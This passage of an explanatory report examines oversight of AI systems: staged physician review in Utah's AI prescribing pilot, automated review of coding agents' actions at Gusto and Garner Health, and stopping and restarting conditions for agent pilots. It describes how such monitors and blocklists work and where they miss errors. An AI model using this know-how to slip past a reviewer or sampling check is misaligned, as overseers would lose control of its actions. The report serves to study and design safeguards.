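The retailer could also write its stopping and restarting conditions before the pilot begins, so that the manager wouldn't have to decide what counts as "confident" while a backlog of refunds was growing. It might stop the agent if two refunds go to the wrong customer in a week, and restart it once staff have found the cause and the agent has handled 300 old tickets in a sandbox without repeating the mistake. By the rule of three, 300 tickets without a repeat can't rule out a rare mistake, so the retailer should restart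 with a low cap.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Nolla Health announced on 5 October 2026 that Utah had authorised a pilot of its AI prescribing system, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The system assesses a patient's acne and can issue a new prescription without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that it can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

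Licensing law required the company to get the state's permission. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes specified rules for twelve months, and only for the services in the company's approved proposal. Nolla can't add a stronger drug on its own, because every party must sign any change to the proposal.

Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows.

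| Patients | What a physician does | What this can reveal | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | How often the physician disagrees with the AI | How refused prescriptions would have turned out |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | How the AI's choices work out without prior approval | Whether rare, serious errors exist |
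| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Whether quality is changing | Most individual errors |

The first stage protects patients best, provided the physician checks carefully, but it provides limited evidence. If 1% of prescriptions contained a serious error, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also accept it too readily. For some patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's proposal, which would make agreement between the two more informative.

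In the second stage, an error can reach a patient before the physician sees it, but the state learns what happens when the AI acts first. The additional 400 patients also make errors much easier to detect, since a 1% error rate would almost certainly produce at least one error among them. Even 500 patients without a serious error would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6%. That may be tolerable for a cream that sometimes causes a rash, but not for a drug that can damage the liver. The short list of treatments therefore protects patients in a way the review stages can't.

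Weekly samples are most useful for detecting changes, such as a software update that makes the AI worse. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, the chance of finding at least one error in a week's sample rises from 18% to 64%. The physician could easily find no errors in the first week, and finding one wouldn't prove that anything had changed.

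Physicians' reviews also don't show whether patients' acne improved, since finding that out requires following patients for weeks. If the physician sees only what a patient told the AI, neither will know about an allergy the patient forgot to mention. The agreement allows Nolla to share data with state-vetted auditors for statistical validation, so outsiders may be able to check more than the reviews.

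Patient numbers are a weak condition for moving to the next stage, because reaching the 101st patient doesn't show that the AI prescribed well for the first 100. A limit on the share of prescriptions that physicians had to correct would tie the AI's autonomy to its performance.

As a condition of the trial, the agreement also prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The state reviews those terms before launch. Liability affects how much review is worth paying for to the company. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are wrong, each wrong one does $2,000 of harm, and a $5 review catches half of them. Each review then prevents $10 of harm on average. If the company could pass 90% of the harm on to patients, a review would save it only $1, so it would have little financial reason to pay for one.

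A safeguard that a company can afford during a pilot may become too expensive as the service grows. At the same invented cost of $5 per review, reviewing all of the first 500 patients would cost $2,500, which is little for a company launching a medical product. But Bruce reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If 10,000 people joined in a month at that price, reviewing each of them would cost $50,000, slightly more than their first month's fees. Nolla would then need to review fewer decisions or charge more.

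### How Gusto and Garner Health adopted automated review

Two Anthropic customers switched from individual approvals and fixed lists to automated review of their coding agents' actions. The accounts come from Anthropic, which chose the customers and was promoting the feature.

Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted automated review because its engineers were tired of approval prompts and were starting to bypass permission checks altogether. For those engineers, automated review was an extra safeguard as well as a way to work faster.

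Since mid-May 2026, about 10% of Gusto's sessions have included at least one blocked action. This figure can't establish that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, though Anthropic presents it as evidence of that. At the 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks in Anthropic's March tests, about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless actions would include a block even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were blocked correctly.

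Garner Health, a health-benefits company, made automated review the default for all 550 employees through centrally managed settings. Until then, its development process relied on lists of permitted commands that staff compiled by hand. A reviewing model can evaluate commands that aren't on any list, but it will sometimes make mistakes, whereas a fixed list produces the same result every time.

Administrators can list additional actions that the reviewing model must never approve, even if an employee asks for them. The defaults already include sending code or secrets to outside systems. An employee who needs to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The retailer could use a similar rule for exporting customer records and let the reviewing model handle less dangerous requests.

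Anthropic describes teams at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro that use automated review while agents work and have people review the finished code. At Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the results in the morning. This lets agents work for hours without human supervision, and the company can still reject the code before it goes live.

On 14 August, automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on plans for individuals and small teams. Enterprise customers could use it immediately but had to switch it on themselves, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change and had to work with the cloud companies through which some customers buy Claude. Enterprise customers also still paid for the extra computing the feature used, while customers on the other plans no longer did.

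Anthropic planned to change the enterprise default within about a month. In an update on 22 October, about six weeks after that period ended, it still promised to email administrators before the change reached their organisations. This appears to be the latest public statement on the change, and it gives no date. The delay is probably due more to the time large organisations need to review a new default than to refusal to use it, since companies such as Garner Health had already chosen it.

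### Fear and safeguards

Fear of OpenClaw clearly prevented one risky way of using an agent, which is a much narrower effect than preventing experiments. Grad's startup and the Meta team could have tested another agent, or run OpenClaw on a separate machine, without breaking the rules they had been given. People who think fear prevents experiments can still point to some companies that banned OpenClaw before it had harmed them, and to CloudOne Digital, whose rule was broad enough to stop even a sandboxed trial on its own systems.

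The Utah case best supports the view that safeguards make experiments possible, because the state's permission depends on Nolla following its safety protocol. But the obstacle there was the law, and Nolla was willing to apply for an exemption. Engineers at Gusto were already using agents, so automated review changed how the company supervised the work but didn't determine whether it began.

OpenAI's pause fits parts of both views. The company stopped the work over concern about a specific failure and resumed after blocking the route involved. Setting a condition for restarting makes it easier to resume, because people then know what to fix. A ban without such a condition can stay in place long after the problem has gone, because nobody has a reason to reopen the question.

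These cases don't show how often fear keeps companies from using agents. A company that quietly decides against an agent doesn't sign an agreement with a state or appear in a supplier's list of customers, and the surveys on stalled pilots don't measure how often this happens. The OpenClaw bans could still help show what holds companies back. If developers fix the tool's known weaknesses and the companies then allow it on isolated machines, missing safeguards were probably the main obstacle. If the bans remain even then, the companies may distrust agents more generally, or may just have no use for OpenClaw that is worth the trouble.
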